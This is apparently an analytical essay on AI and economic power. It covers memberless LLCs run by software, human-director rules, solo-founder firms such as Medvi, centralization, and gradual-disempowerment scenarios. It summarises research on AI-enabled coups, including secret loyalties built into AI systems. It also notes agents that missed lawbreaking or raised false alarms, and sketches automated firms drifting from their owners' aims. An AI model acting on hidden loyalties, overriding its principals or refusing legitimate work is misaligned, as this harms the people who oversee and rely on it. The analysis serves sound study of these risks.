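The LLC is the legal person, not the software, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to what the software does. If the software accepts a supplier's offer, the LLC has a contract. The software needn't be very intelligent, but the LLC would lose any lawsuit by default if it had no way to hire a lawyer. The programmer could prevent that by putting a lawyer on retainer before she leaves. The LLC would have to obey the same laws as any other business.

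### Whether courts would accept it

The most obvious objection to a company without people is that the law dissolves an LLC that has no members. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state laws, this happens after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York allows 180 days, or another period that the operating agreement sets.

Bayern replies that the 90-day limit is only a default, which the operating agreement can change. The act lists the grounds for dissolution that members can't waive, and having no members isn't among them. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, finds this reading plausible but is unsure whether such a company would be lawful after 90 days. A dissolved LLC can still hold property and go to court while someone winds up its affairs. This may take years, but the company is supposed to be closing down during that time.

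Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, objects to the whole idea. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies on definitions such as New York's, in which an LLC is an organisation "of one or more persons", and concludes that a company without members is no longer an LLC. Bayern answers that this definition applies unless the context requires otherwise, and that the same statute provides for periods with no members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members, and sets no default deadline for finding one. Lawyers use such rules to keep "shelf" companies ready for future owners. But a shelf company does nothing while it waits, so these rules are weak evidence that legislators meant to let a memberless company trade for decades.

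Scherer also expects courts to reject the result as absurd. Bayern asks what a judge would do in practice. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out about it eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. Giving it back to the seller, who has already been paid, would hardly be fair. This is a good reason not to undo past sales, but not to let the company keep operating. A court could let the purchase stand and order the LLC to wind up, although someone would then have to decide who gets the remaining money.

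Bayern also describes methods that don't depend on the fourth step. The programmer could form two LLCs and make each the only member of the other before she withdraws, or she could keep human members but make them powerless. In one of his examples, an LLC has 1,000 members chosen almost at random, and any change needs the agreement of 990. The founder pays 20 of them to vote against everything, so at most 980 can ever agree, though paying 11 would be enough. Four people who support the project could achieve much the same by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

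Courts would probably find these arrangements harder to reject, because the company formally has members. Operating agreements are also private, so outsiders might never learn that software controlled the company. By contrast, a single ordinary owner could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the profits.

### When the law requires a human director

Corporations look like a harder case because Delaware law requires each director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, and Fagan finds the same requirement across American jurisdictions. Bayern therefore thought software couldn't run a corporation alone.

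LoPucki disagrees, because Delaware also lets a corporation's founding document replace the board with another form of management. To test this, LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation, which has no board and is managed by another company, BA 230 LLC. The state accepted the registration. This suggests that a company may be able to avoid the requirement for human directors by having no directors, though it doesn't show how a court would rule in a dispute.

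LoPucki also compared eight types of company outside the United States, under the laws of around 2018. Two, in the Cayman Islands and the emirate of Ras Al Khaimah, needed no human manager. The other six needed at least one person in a formal post. Germany, for example, required a human director, and India required a limited liability partnership to have two "designated partners", whose duties were to file documents and bear any penalties. In Britain, two companies serving as directors could outvote the one human director. The post seemed to call for independent judgement only in Switzerland and China. Elsewhere, LoPucki argues, an algorithm could hire someone to follow its instructions, and in most places it could replace anyone who refused.

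### Competition between jurisdictions

LoPucki calls a legal entity with no human controller an "algorithmic entity" and argues that no single government could prevent such entities. A company can register in one place and operate in another, and its internal rules generally follow the law of the place where it registered. A government that banned algorithmic entities would lose some registration fees, and the companies could register elsewhere. Registration takes as little as an hour in some places and costs as little as $70 in others.

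Software can also spread its risk by copying itself. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are each 90 percent likely to adopt a ban. An algorithm with a company in each would expect one to survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one company survived would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent. With 50 jurisdictions it would be over 99 percent. Governments influence one another, however, so the true chance could be much lower, especially if they agreed on a common rule.

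In 2021, Wyoming brought decentralized autonomous organizations, which are based on cryptocurrency, under its LLC law. *Wyoming’s DAO Statutes* (2023) reports that legislators in other states soon introduced similar bills. Idaho and Utah, by contrast, have passed laws that bar courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognizing AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026).

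Bayern's method may still work under a law of this kind, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the software as a person. Legislators who wanted to stop it would probably have to restrict who or what may control a company. Even then, a company formed in another state might be able to do business in theirs.

This kind of competition matters less for heavy industry. LoPucki acknowledges that governments can seize property within their borders and set conditions for doing business there, although they rarely use this power to regulate how foreign companies govern themselves. A rolling mill can't move abroad overnight as an online storage broker can. Algorithmic entities are therefore more likely to spread among online services than among the mines, power stations and factories that a machine economy would need.

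Banks may be another obstacle. LoPucki describes an experiment in which the researcher J.C. Sharman asked 54 firms in 22 countries to set up a company for him without certified proof of his identity. Seventeen were willing, but only two of those offered an anonymous bank account. Sharman did open an account at one of the five largest American banks with a scan of his driving licence, which showed an old address. The experiment dates from 2011 or earlier, and he noted that some of these routes may have closed since.

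Bayern and LoPucki also disagree about how much difference algorithmic entities would make. Bayern argues that software can already do nearly everything such an entity could do, with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that a person has scruples, can go to prison and is hard to copy, and expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime. Both points seem right, but Bayern's matters more for ordinary production. LoPucki suggests that people might launch such entities out of curiosity, to escape liability or to promote an unpopular cause. Few owners of a profitable factory would give it up for these reasons. They are much more likely to keep the profits and let AI make the decisions.

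### Who should own automated earnings

Some automated businesses might still end up without a known owner. Fagan imagines a newsletter whose software collects news stories, emails them to subscribers and takes payment. If the record of its owner were lost, the newsletter could keep running and earning.

Such a business would also be hard to tax. Suppose two identical tax-preparation services each make a profit of $100, and the tax on profits is 25 percent. The one with a known owner keeps $75, while the ownerless one keeps all $100 and so can charge less or expand faster. Fagan worries that untaxed services could gradually displace taxed ones.

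AI agents can also create other agents without being told to. According to Fagan, the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns these new agents. Fagan disagrees and proposes using old rules of property law to decide who owns them.

If people can trace the software to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that gives a calf to the owner of the cow. In his example, a company builds an AI system to find gaps between existing patents and tells it to make a profit. Without the company's knowledge, the system uses some of its discoveries to start a second business that sells medical software. Fagan would give that business to the first company, because companies will invest less in AI if they can't keep what it earns. Accession would also give more property to those who already own the most productive systems, which could concentrate political influence as well as wealth.

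If nobody can trace the software, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it is. Software on one firm's private servers would go to that firm, and software on a commercial cloud would go to the first person to gain decrypted access and take control of it. He wouldn't give cloud software to the cloud provider, which has no more control over the code than anyone else and no more reason to improve it. Nor would he make the government the automatic owner, because the government would have nothing until someone captured the software and, without rivals, would have little reason to capture it quickly.

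Sometimes the software wouldn't be worth capturing. If a business is worth $50,000 to a new owner but breaking its encryption costs $80,000, nobody will try unless a government or charity offers a bounty of more than $30,000. Fagan also suggests bounties for capturing or destroying malicious software.

This scheme would have practical problems. American law forbids breaking into other people's accounts, and Fagan acknowledges that legislators would have to change it. An exception for ownerless software could tempt people to break into software that has an owner and claim they couldn't find one. An owner who hides to avoid tax still has the key and can quietly keep the business going unless somebody else finds it worthwhile to look.

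All these rules ultimately require an owner whom the state can tax and sue. Under them, an AI agent couldn't lawfully keep its earnings and become the independent buyer that some people expect. But the rules don't require the owner to make any of the business's decisions.

### What a human signature secures

A rule that a person must direct a company or approve its decisions provides someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the person really decides anything. One director can sign a purchasing policy that authorizes AI agents to place millions of orders, and never look at any of the orders.

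Directors must still supervise, and American courts may expect a large company to have a system for monitoring whether it obeys the law. Fagan argues that this duty could shrink as AI improves. If tax software became more accurate than human specialists, directors might only need to confirm that it was still better and up to date, much as accountants don't recheck a calculator's sums by hand. The comparison works best where results are easy to verify, and less well for a decision like Mona's to stop ordering food, which was a poor choice of aim rather than an arithmetic mistake.

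The European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk AI systems, not just sign for them. Developers will have to design these systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Businesses that use the systems will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties start in December 2027 for some systems and in August 2028 for others. High-risk uses include hiring and dismissing workers, but not ordinary purchasing.

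A person can have the power to stop a system without deciding each case. Suppose one person oversees software that screens 200,000 job applications a year. Working 1,600 hours a year, they would have about 29 seconds for each application. They would probably check a sample and step in when something looked wrong. That could catch a systematic fault, such as the software rejecting everyone over 50, but would miss most individual errors.

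A ban on dismissals decided by AI alone would have a similar limit. The dismissal at Andon Market would probably have complied, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation. But a manager who approved a hundred such recommendations without opening the files might comply too, unless the law specified what a review must involve.

A company or regulator could test whether a reviewer is actually deciding by secretly adding, say, 100 faulty recommendations to the ones under review. The reviewer is clearly exercising judgement if they stop 95 of them, but mostly just signing if they stop three. The number of refusals alone doesn't settle the question, because a person who approves 999 recommendations out of 1,000 may be inattentive, or the AI may nearly always be right.

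## How a small team could control a large share of production

If AI agents followed instructions reliably, a few people could direct work that now takes thousands of employees and their managers. Whoever wrote the agents' instructions would have far more control over a company than a manager who approves a thousand recommendations without reading them. In 2026, newspapers reported on companies with one or two employees and sales of millions of dollars or more. But a small payroll doesn't show a company's market share or who controls the company.

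### Few workers, few firms and few decision-makers

A firm can have few employees, a market can have few firms, and a firm can leave its main decisions to a few people. Each of these can happen without the others, as the invented examples in the table show.

| Example | Employees per firm | Firms in the market | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance designers who use AI | One | Thousands | Thousands |
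| National supermarket chains | Hundreds of thousands | A few | A few at each head office |
| A town's only power station, which residents run by voting | A dozen | One | Everyone in town |

Only the supermarkets put a large share of production under the control of a small group, and they employ the most people.

Economists often measure market concentration with the four-firm concentration ratio, the combined share of sales of the four largest firms. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that the ratio for American retail has risen from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the ratio has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

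Most of this rise in concentration happened before AI agents existed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking it to older information technology, which found that firms that invested heavily in computers grew larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. National figures can exaggerate the loss of choice. Much of the increase in retail concentration came from chains expanding into new regions, and when a chain opens a town's second supermarket, shoppers there have more choice even if national concentration rises.

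### The boom in one-person businesses

The US Census Bureau separates applications for new businesses that are likely to hire people from all others, which are mostly for one-person businesses. The Nasdaq Economic Institute, a research group at the company that runs the stock exchange, found that one-person applications had risen by more than 20 percent since early 2025, while applications from likely employers were largely flat (Axios, 2026, *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom*). Nearly half of the growth came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology and finance. By August, one-person businesses were filing about 90,000 more applications a month than in early 2025, the study's author, Michael Normyle, said in an interview (Praissman and Normyle, 2026, *The One-Person Business Boom*).

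Normyle thinks AI makes more business ideas profitable by lowering startup costs. Suppose an idea would bring in $6,000 a month and its founder needs $4,000 to live on. If the business needs a programmer at $8,000 a month, it will never open. If a $200 AI subscription replaces the programmer, the founder keeps $5,800.

AI is probably only part of the explanation. Axios reports that changes in tax policy pushed people who sell on sites like Etsy and eBay to register as businesses, and Normyle says a weak job market may have led some people to work for themselves. He warns against drawing strong conclusions so early. An extra 90,000 applications a month is about 1.1 million a year in an economy with 160 million employees, and some of these businesses may never trade.

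Hiring plans are also less clear than "flat" suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports the Bank of America Institute's finding that applications from likely employers were 15.1 percent higher in January than a year earlier, while those with explicit plans to hire fell by 4.4 percent. One month's figures are weak evidence, but the fall in explicit plans is consistent with founders putting off hiring.

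Most one-person businesses are tiny, but a few are much larger. The United States has 29.8 million firms without employees, with total revenue of about $1.7 trillion, or roughly $57,000 each (Fortune, 2026). According to Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, the payment company Stripe found that the number of people earning over $1 million a year in revenue on their own doubled between 2023 and 2025, to several thousand, and the number earning over $10 million nearly tripled. Older official figures may not count such firms accurately. Until 2022, the Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue had employees and reclassified it accordingly, according to *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026).

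Revenue gains among single-founder start-ups have gone mostly to those at the top. Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* compares the first six months of revenue at single-founder start-ups that used Stripe's incorporation service. Median revenue fell by 23 percent in 2025, while revenue at the top tenth rose by 19 percent. Top founders' revenue was 61 times the median, up from 34 times four years earlier. One likely reason is that AI makes it easier to build a product but no easier to find customers, so more founders compete for the same buyers.

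A company with a single founder may still have staff. Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025* found that start-ups with one founder hire their first employee sooner than those with several. Start-ups built around AI also employ people, though considerably fewer than conventional ones. Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School found that they had 25 percent fewer employees on average, according to Asia Business Daily.

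### Medvi and revenue per employee

In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that technology executives in a group chat had a bet on when the first one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear. The best-known candidate is Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher founded it with $20,000, and it had more than $401 million in sales in its first year, according to *Code, Cash and Consequence*. Medvi projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026 with two full-time employees, Gallagher and his brother, according to *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026).

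The *New York Times* said it had checked Medvi's revenue and profits against the company's financial records, so the past sales are probably real. The $1.8 billion is only a projection. It also measures sales, not the company's value, so Medvi hasn't settled the bet even if one doesn't count the brother.

Sales of $1.8 billion would come to $900 million per employee, but many other people do Medvi's work. It uses contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies, and two other companies handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Medvi reported 250,000 customers at the end of 2025. Spending just 15 minutes a year on each would take about 39 full-time clinicians.

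Revenue per employee goes up whenever a firm moves work to contractors. If a company with 100 employees and revenue of $50 million dismisses 90 of them and hires them back through an agency, its revenue per employee rises from $500,000 to $5 million, although the same people are doing the same work. The figure is misleading for the leading AI companies too, because much of their revenue pays for chips, data centres and electricity, and the people who make these work for other companies. Subtracting payments to suppliers before dividing by the number of employees would give a fairer comparison.

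Medvi is therefore weak evidence that AI can replace a large company's staff, but better evidence that two people can direct a large volume of sales if other firms provide everything else. But in February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned Medvi about claims that falsely implied the agency had approved its products, and threatened to seize goods or seek a court order. Medvi replied that the website belonged to a marketing affiliate. Buntz also found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Facebook and other Meta platforms, many of which appeared to feature invented doctors. A larger company might have had a lawyer who objected to them. The Straits Times' *So, you want to be a solopreneur* (2026) concludes that a one-person business is limited by its founder's knowledge.

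### How many managers a company needs

AI could also let a small team run a large company directly by reducing the need for managers. A manager's span of control is the number of people (or agents) who report to that manager. If everyone has the same span s, and N workers fill the bottom level exactly,

number of managers = (N − 1) ÷ (s − 1)

A company with 4,096 workers needs 585 managers if each manages eight people: 512 supervisors, 64 managers above them, eight directors and a chief executive. If each manages 64, it needs only 65 managers, on two levels. But a manager who works 40 hours a week then has 37 minutes for each person instead of five hours. Managing so many people is practical only if they seldom need help.

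Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a model of firms in which help is the scarce resource. Workers attempt problems of varying difficulty and pass those they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, called solvers. In a simple version of this,

span = 1 ÷ (q × h)

where q is the share of problems that workers pass on, and h is the time a solver spends on one, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on each problem. If workers pass on a quarter of their problems and h is one half, a solver can support eight workers. The span reaches 64 only if workers pass on one problem in 32. OpenAI's researchers had to step in on more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed, so for work of that kind, wide spans are probably still some way off.

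Ide and Talamàs then add AI to the model. If AI agents can work on their own and are about as capable as ordinary workers, the most knowledgeable people switch from helping human staff to directing agents. The least knowledgeable people lose because they compete with the agents and have to turn to less capable solvers for help. If the agents are as capable as human solvers, the least knowledgeable people gain because they can get expert help cheaply, while some former solvers go back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases.

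The results change if AI can only advise people. The least knowledgeable then benefit most, but the economy produces less. A law that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore spread the gains more widely but reduce output.

In this model, every firm can use the same AI. An expert who directs 64 agents can run a small company, but ten thousand other experts can do the same and compete with it. Asia Business Daily reports that founders already worry about copycats, because AI lets rivals build similar services quickly. Wider spans of control let a small team run a large firm, but that firm can have a large share of the market only if something keeps competitors out, such as a patent, a brand, a mine or a better model that nobody else can use.

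### What head office doesn't know

Head offices also struggle to control a lot of production because they don't know enough about it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in 1945. He said nobody can gather all the facts that good decisions require, because they are scattered among many people, they keep changing, and some are hard to put into words. For example, a haulier may know which trucks are about to leave half empty. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions.

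Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this limit by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send anywhere, and by letting head office process far more of that data. Walmart, for instance, can now learn the buying habits of a shop's customers from its sales records.

They model a head office and N local managers, such as the managers of a café chain. Head office can keep track of only K cafés. Coordinating the cafés multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone, without head office. If head office can acquire the managers' knowledge, central ownership is certain to produce more when

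λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)]

Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is 0.2, and coordination makes effort 50 percent more valuable, so λ is 1.5. Head office then has to track at least 81 cafés to be sure of doing better. If it can track only ten, coordination would have to make effort twelve times as valuable. Central ownership might still do better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

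The result reverses if managers can't pass on what they know. Local ownership is then better, because a manager who owns the café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Recording that knowledge removes much of local ownership's advantage.

Companies centralized some decisions long before today's AI. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. One of the company's founders said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases are good evidence that companies centralize decisions when information can travel between headquarters and local sites. But both companies are chains that sell standard goods, and such chains are probably among the easiest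 businesses to run from a distance.

The same approach can fail, as the Stockholm café shows. The baristas there noticed the empty display, but Mona controlled the orders. A camera could have recorded the empty display, but Mona would still have had to understand why it mattered.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge other limits. AI does worse in rare situations with little data, and a machine on the spot can react faster than one far away. Laws may also require local people to make decisions. In Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu notes that Hayek was writing about knowledge that by its nature can't enter into statistics. Even a very powerful language model might therefore miss it. Acemoglu also points out that large companies whose business is centralizing information are leading AI's development.

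AI can also decentralize knowledge. An independent café with a good AI model could have the purchasing and pricing expertise that only chains could once afford. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this but expect centralization where coordination matters a lot. In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb says their framework rightly draws attention to the possibility of centralization. Centralization is therefore a reasonable forecast for chains and logistics networks, but it is much more speculative for a whole economy, because it assumes that AI will match people at nearly all cognitive work.

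### When staff can't refuse

Even a leader who knows everything usually needs other people to carry out orders, and they can resign, strike or go to the press. Suppose an owner wants to hide a dangerous fault, and each employee who knows about it has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If the employees decide independently, the chance that ten of them all keep quiet is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60 percent. With a hundred employees it is only 0.6 percent. Replacing 90 of the hundred with AI agents that never speak out would bring it back up to 60.

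*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies similar reasoning to governments. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only the leader. The paper also describes how a developer could secretly build loyalty to one person into systems that the army or the government then adopts, and how a few people could keep the best AI for weapons, strategy and hacking to themselves. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters, and argues that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

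All this is a forecast, since it depends on future AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning and cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to their best systems. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Developers could also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders, but this may take some work. The onion contract at Anthropic's office shop suggests that current agents may miss actual lawbreaking, and the agent that tried to alert the FBI while running a simulated vending business suggests that they may also raise false alarms. Systems that refuse too often could cause an honest employer almost as much trouble as fully obedient ones could cause everyone else.

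A leader who relied on machines instead of people would also have to trust the machines. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, an online summary of the report, objects that anyone who seizes power with AI can't easily use people to keep the AI under control, so the plotter might lose power too.

Automation may at first give the remaining human workers more power. In the earlier example of a human bottleneck, losing half of the remaining workers cut output by nearly half. In that situation, a strike by a few electricians could do as much damage as a strike by thousands of employees does now. The electricians would lose this power only when machines could do their work too.

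### Whether leaders would still need people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect people to lose influence even if nobody plans a coup. They compare AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue can neglect its people's schools and health because it doesn't depend on taxing their work. Most modern states become richer when their people are educated and productive. If AI did nearly all the work, they argue, governments and companies would lose this reason to invest in people.

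One prediction is "pyramid replacement", in which AI takes over a company's junior jobs first and then works its way up. A company with 4,096 workers and 585 managers would have only the managers left after the first step. Replacing the 512 supervisors would leave 73 people, and one more step would leave just the eight directors and the chief executive. Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) notes that one barrier is tacit knowledge, the skills people have but can't easily explain. A company that stops hiring juniors may also run out of people who can become seniors.

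The comparison with oil is useful, but it doesn't make the outcome inevitable. Norway earns a lot from oil and still spends heavily on education and health. Rich democracies also pay for retirees' pensions and medical care, which would make little sense if governments only invested in future workers. Pensioners can vote, and many people think society owes them support. Drago and Laine themselves want to make institutions more democratic as AI becomes more powerful, so the strength of those institutions matters at least as much as the technology. The danger is greatest where people have few political rights and depend mainly on their value as workers.

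### Competitors and suppliers

The concentration of firms is the only one of these trends that already gives small groups control over large markets, and much of it predates modern AI. One-person businesses have also become more common, but this has mostly added small firms. No company is yet known to run a large share of any industry with only a handful of people and without many contractors.

A small group could still gain control indirectly if all the small firms relied on the same few AI suppliers. If a million separately owned businesses rented one company's model, that company could raise their costs or cut them off.

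Open models, which anyone can download and run, limit the power of AI suppliers. Asia Business Daily describes a founder with no staff who sells AI tools to over 10,000 paying customers. Fees for Anthropic's Claude made some of the accounts unprofitable, so the founder switched to a free Chinese model. Having that alternative limited what Anthropic could charge, at least for that work.

Open models generally trail the best ones by months. If they are eight months behind and the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, the best agents can do tasks four times as long. That hardly matters for answering customers' emails, but it could be decisive in designing chips or attacking computer networks. Users of a free model also need computers and electricity to run it, and manufacturers need equipment such as rolling mills. Cheap AI therefore helps new competitors most in software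 and office services, and much less in the heavy industries that a machine economy would need most.

A team with obedient AI would still depend on outsiders. A power company can disconnect a data centre, a bank can close an account, and a court can order property seized. Medvi had only two employees, but outside clinicians had the right to refuse a prescription, and the FDA could threaten to seize its goods. These outside checks currently limit a small team more than its own staff does.

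Outside checks on a small team could weaken over time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that large firms can use their wealth to influence lawmakers, and that AI companies also shape what people read. A company could buy its own power stations and chip plants, as some steelmakers own mines. Its suppliers might also automate, so that each had fewer employees who could refuse its orders. If an AI agent at the power company handled every request for electricity, the data centre would stay connected unless someone had instructed the agent when to refuse.

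## Whether competition would push human interests out

Some writers on AI think production could drift away from what people want without anyone planning it, because firms that took human interests into account would lose business to firms that didn't. The economy might keep running, and even growing, while serving almost nobody. This differs from a small team taking over an industry, since the team would at least want something from it.

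### From Bostrom's empty Disneyland to gradual disempowerment

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a civilization that keeps growing after it has optimized away human consciousness, and called it a "Disneyland with no children" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the machines could enjoy things, they could enjoy what that civilization produced, but there would still be no people to do so.

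*Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes how a company that makes batteries for electric cars might stop serving human interests. At first, the inventor believes in progress, the workers are supporting their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises its profits. Later, an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could go on building mines and factories that no person wanted. Alexander didn't expect this to happen, because he thought superintelligent AI would transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

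In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that can manage their staff, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages at first. Eventually the firms no longer need to please anyone, and they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

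Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, but the ending stays the same. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, who will keep going if one of them wanders off. On this view, fixing the AI at one company wouldn't be enough, because its competitors would carry on.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to governments and culture. They also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford basic necessities.

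The economic argument has five premises. Automated firms outcompete those that wait for people and come to trade mostly with each other. Human wages and spending shrink, land and energy go to the highest bidder, and governments that depend on automated firms for revenue have less reason to listen to citizens.

### What waiting for people costs

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why automated firms would outcompete firms that rely on people. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, but a person needs years of training. Employers of people face minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, few of which have equivalents for AI. If people expect machines to learn a skill soon, they have less reason to learn it themselves, so human workers could become less competitive even before machines can do the work.

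Businesses run by AI agents have mostly lost money so far, and agents still need help with many longer tasks, so the premise depends on agents improving.

Even with better agents, the cost of waiting for human approval depends on how much a firm could earn in the meantime. Suppose a firm with sales of €100 million a year has people approve its deals, and this delays each payment by five days, so that about €1.4 million is held up at any time. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the delay costs about €70,000 a year, or 0.07 percent of sales, and many owners would pay that for some control. But in an economy that doubles every year, as in Binder's calculation, the same money could earn 100 percent a year. The delay would then cost 1.4 percent of sales, which is a lot for a business with thin margins. The pressure to drop human approval would therefore be weak at first and much stronger once the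 machine economy was growing fast.

Firms can also avoid waiting for people to approve each deal by having them approve budgets and audit the results afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight can work, because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. This is plausible for individual decisions but less so for results, since shareholders can notice that a steel company has stopped paying dividends without understanding how its mills work. Competition will probably remove people from routine decisions long before it stops them from choosing firms' aims.

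### Loops of trade without customers

Slate Star Codex gives a simple example of firms that need only each other. One company turns steel into mining robots, another uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes 10 tons of steel to build and mines enough ore for 15 tons before it wears out. A hundred robots then yield 1,500 tons, enough for 150 robots, and the loop grows by half with each generation. (A real loop would also have to supply its own energy, chips and everything else that closure requires.)

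The owners could take 5 of every 15 tons and sell them to carmakers. The loop would then stay the same size and supply people indefinitely, even though two thirds of its steel still went into robots. Whether the loop serves people depends on who gets the surplus, not on how much of the trade is between firms. For example, nearly all of voestalpine's customers are businesses, but people still travel on its rails.

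Alexander raised an objection to his own scenario. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve some person, at least indirectly. Nobody has a reason to pay for a loop of companies that serves no one, so such a loop would have to form by accident.

He mentions one accidental loop, in which two pricing programs raised the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. If, for example, one program always sets its price 30 percent above its rival's, and the rival sets its price 1 percent below the first's, prices rise by about 29 percent a round, and a $100 book passes $20 million after 49 rounds. But a seller can raise a price without producing anything, whereas companies that trade steel for robots have to produce real goods in every round, so the book is weak evidence that a whole economy could slip into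 such a loop.

Alexander also suggests that human interests could be lost more gradually. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a consumer, and each passes on 99 percent of what its customer wants, about 37 percent of what the consumer wants reaches the mine (0.99¹⁰⁰). However, customers at each step correct such errors by refusing to pay for the wrong product, as a carmaker would if it received useless steel, without waiting for drivers to complain.

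### Owners who could claim the profits

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending has held fairly steady at about 70 percent of American GDP, and that labour's share has stayed around 60 percent for over a century. These figures show how much the economy depends on people, but the predicted decline has not appeared in them yet. The prediction depends on AI, unlike earlier machines, being able to do nearly everything a worker does.

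If wages did collapse, people could still spend what they earn as owners. They should be the "stockholders of last resort", as Alexander puts it, because even when funds own other funds, people ultimately own the shares. A fully automated firm can compete as hard as any other and still pay its profits to shareholders, who can spend them on what they like.

The production web scenario has a serious problem. Critch describes each firm's goal as roughly "maximizing production", but few shareholders want production for its own sake. A company that expands forever and ignores requests for a dividend is not doing what its owners asked. According to Critch, the firms' real objectives came from training on whatever business practices worked early on, and nobody can read those objectives. If so, the scenario requires faulty AI as well as competition.

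One reply is that each board might knowingly give its AI more freedom and fewer checks because rival boards were doing the same. They might all prefer to slow down together, but none would want to go first. This makes neglect more likely, but it doesn't explain why a board would keep neglecting its own interests after the dividends stopped.

Another reply is that owners who spend their profits will grow more slowly than those who reinvest everything, and will eventually own almost nothing. Suppose all owners earn the same return, and one of them spends a fraction d of it on people while the rest spend nothing. By the time the others' wealth has grown by a factor of G, the spender has kept

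share of original position = G^(−d)

| Part of returns spent on people | Kept after tenfold growth | Kept after thousandfold growth | Kept after millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| 5% | 89% | 71% | 50% |
| 20% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 32% | 3% | 0.1% |

If an owner spends 5 percent of returns on people, their wealth relative to owners who reinvest everything falls by less than a third while the economy grows a thousandfold. That growth would take ten years even if the economy doubled annually, and the amount spent on people would rise about 700-fold. This kind of competition would ruin an owner who spent half of the returns, but it is far too slow to eliminate one who spent a little. The calculation assumes that nobody takes the owner's property by force.

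Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's historical argument that owning capital doesn't guarantee power. English landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. They didn't go hungry, though, so the example supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute.

The shareholder objection also applies only to shareholders. Someone with no shares, wage or transfers gets nothing from a company, even one that serves its owners perfectly.

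### Machines that favour their own copies

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) challenges the idea that ownership protects people. In its model, people own every firm and the whole electricity supply but still end up with nothing to consume.

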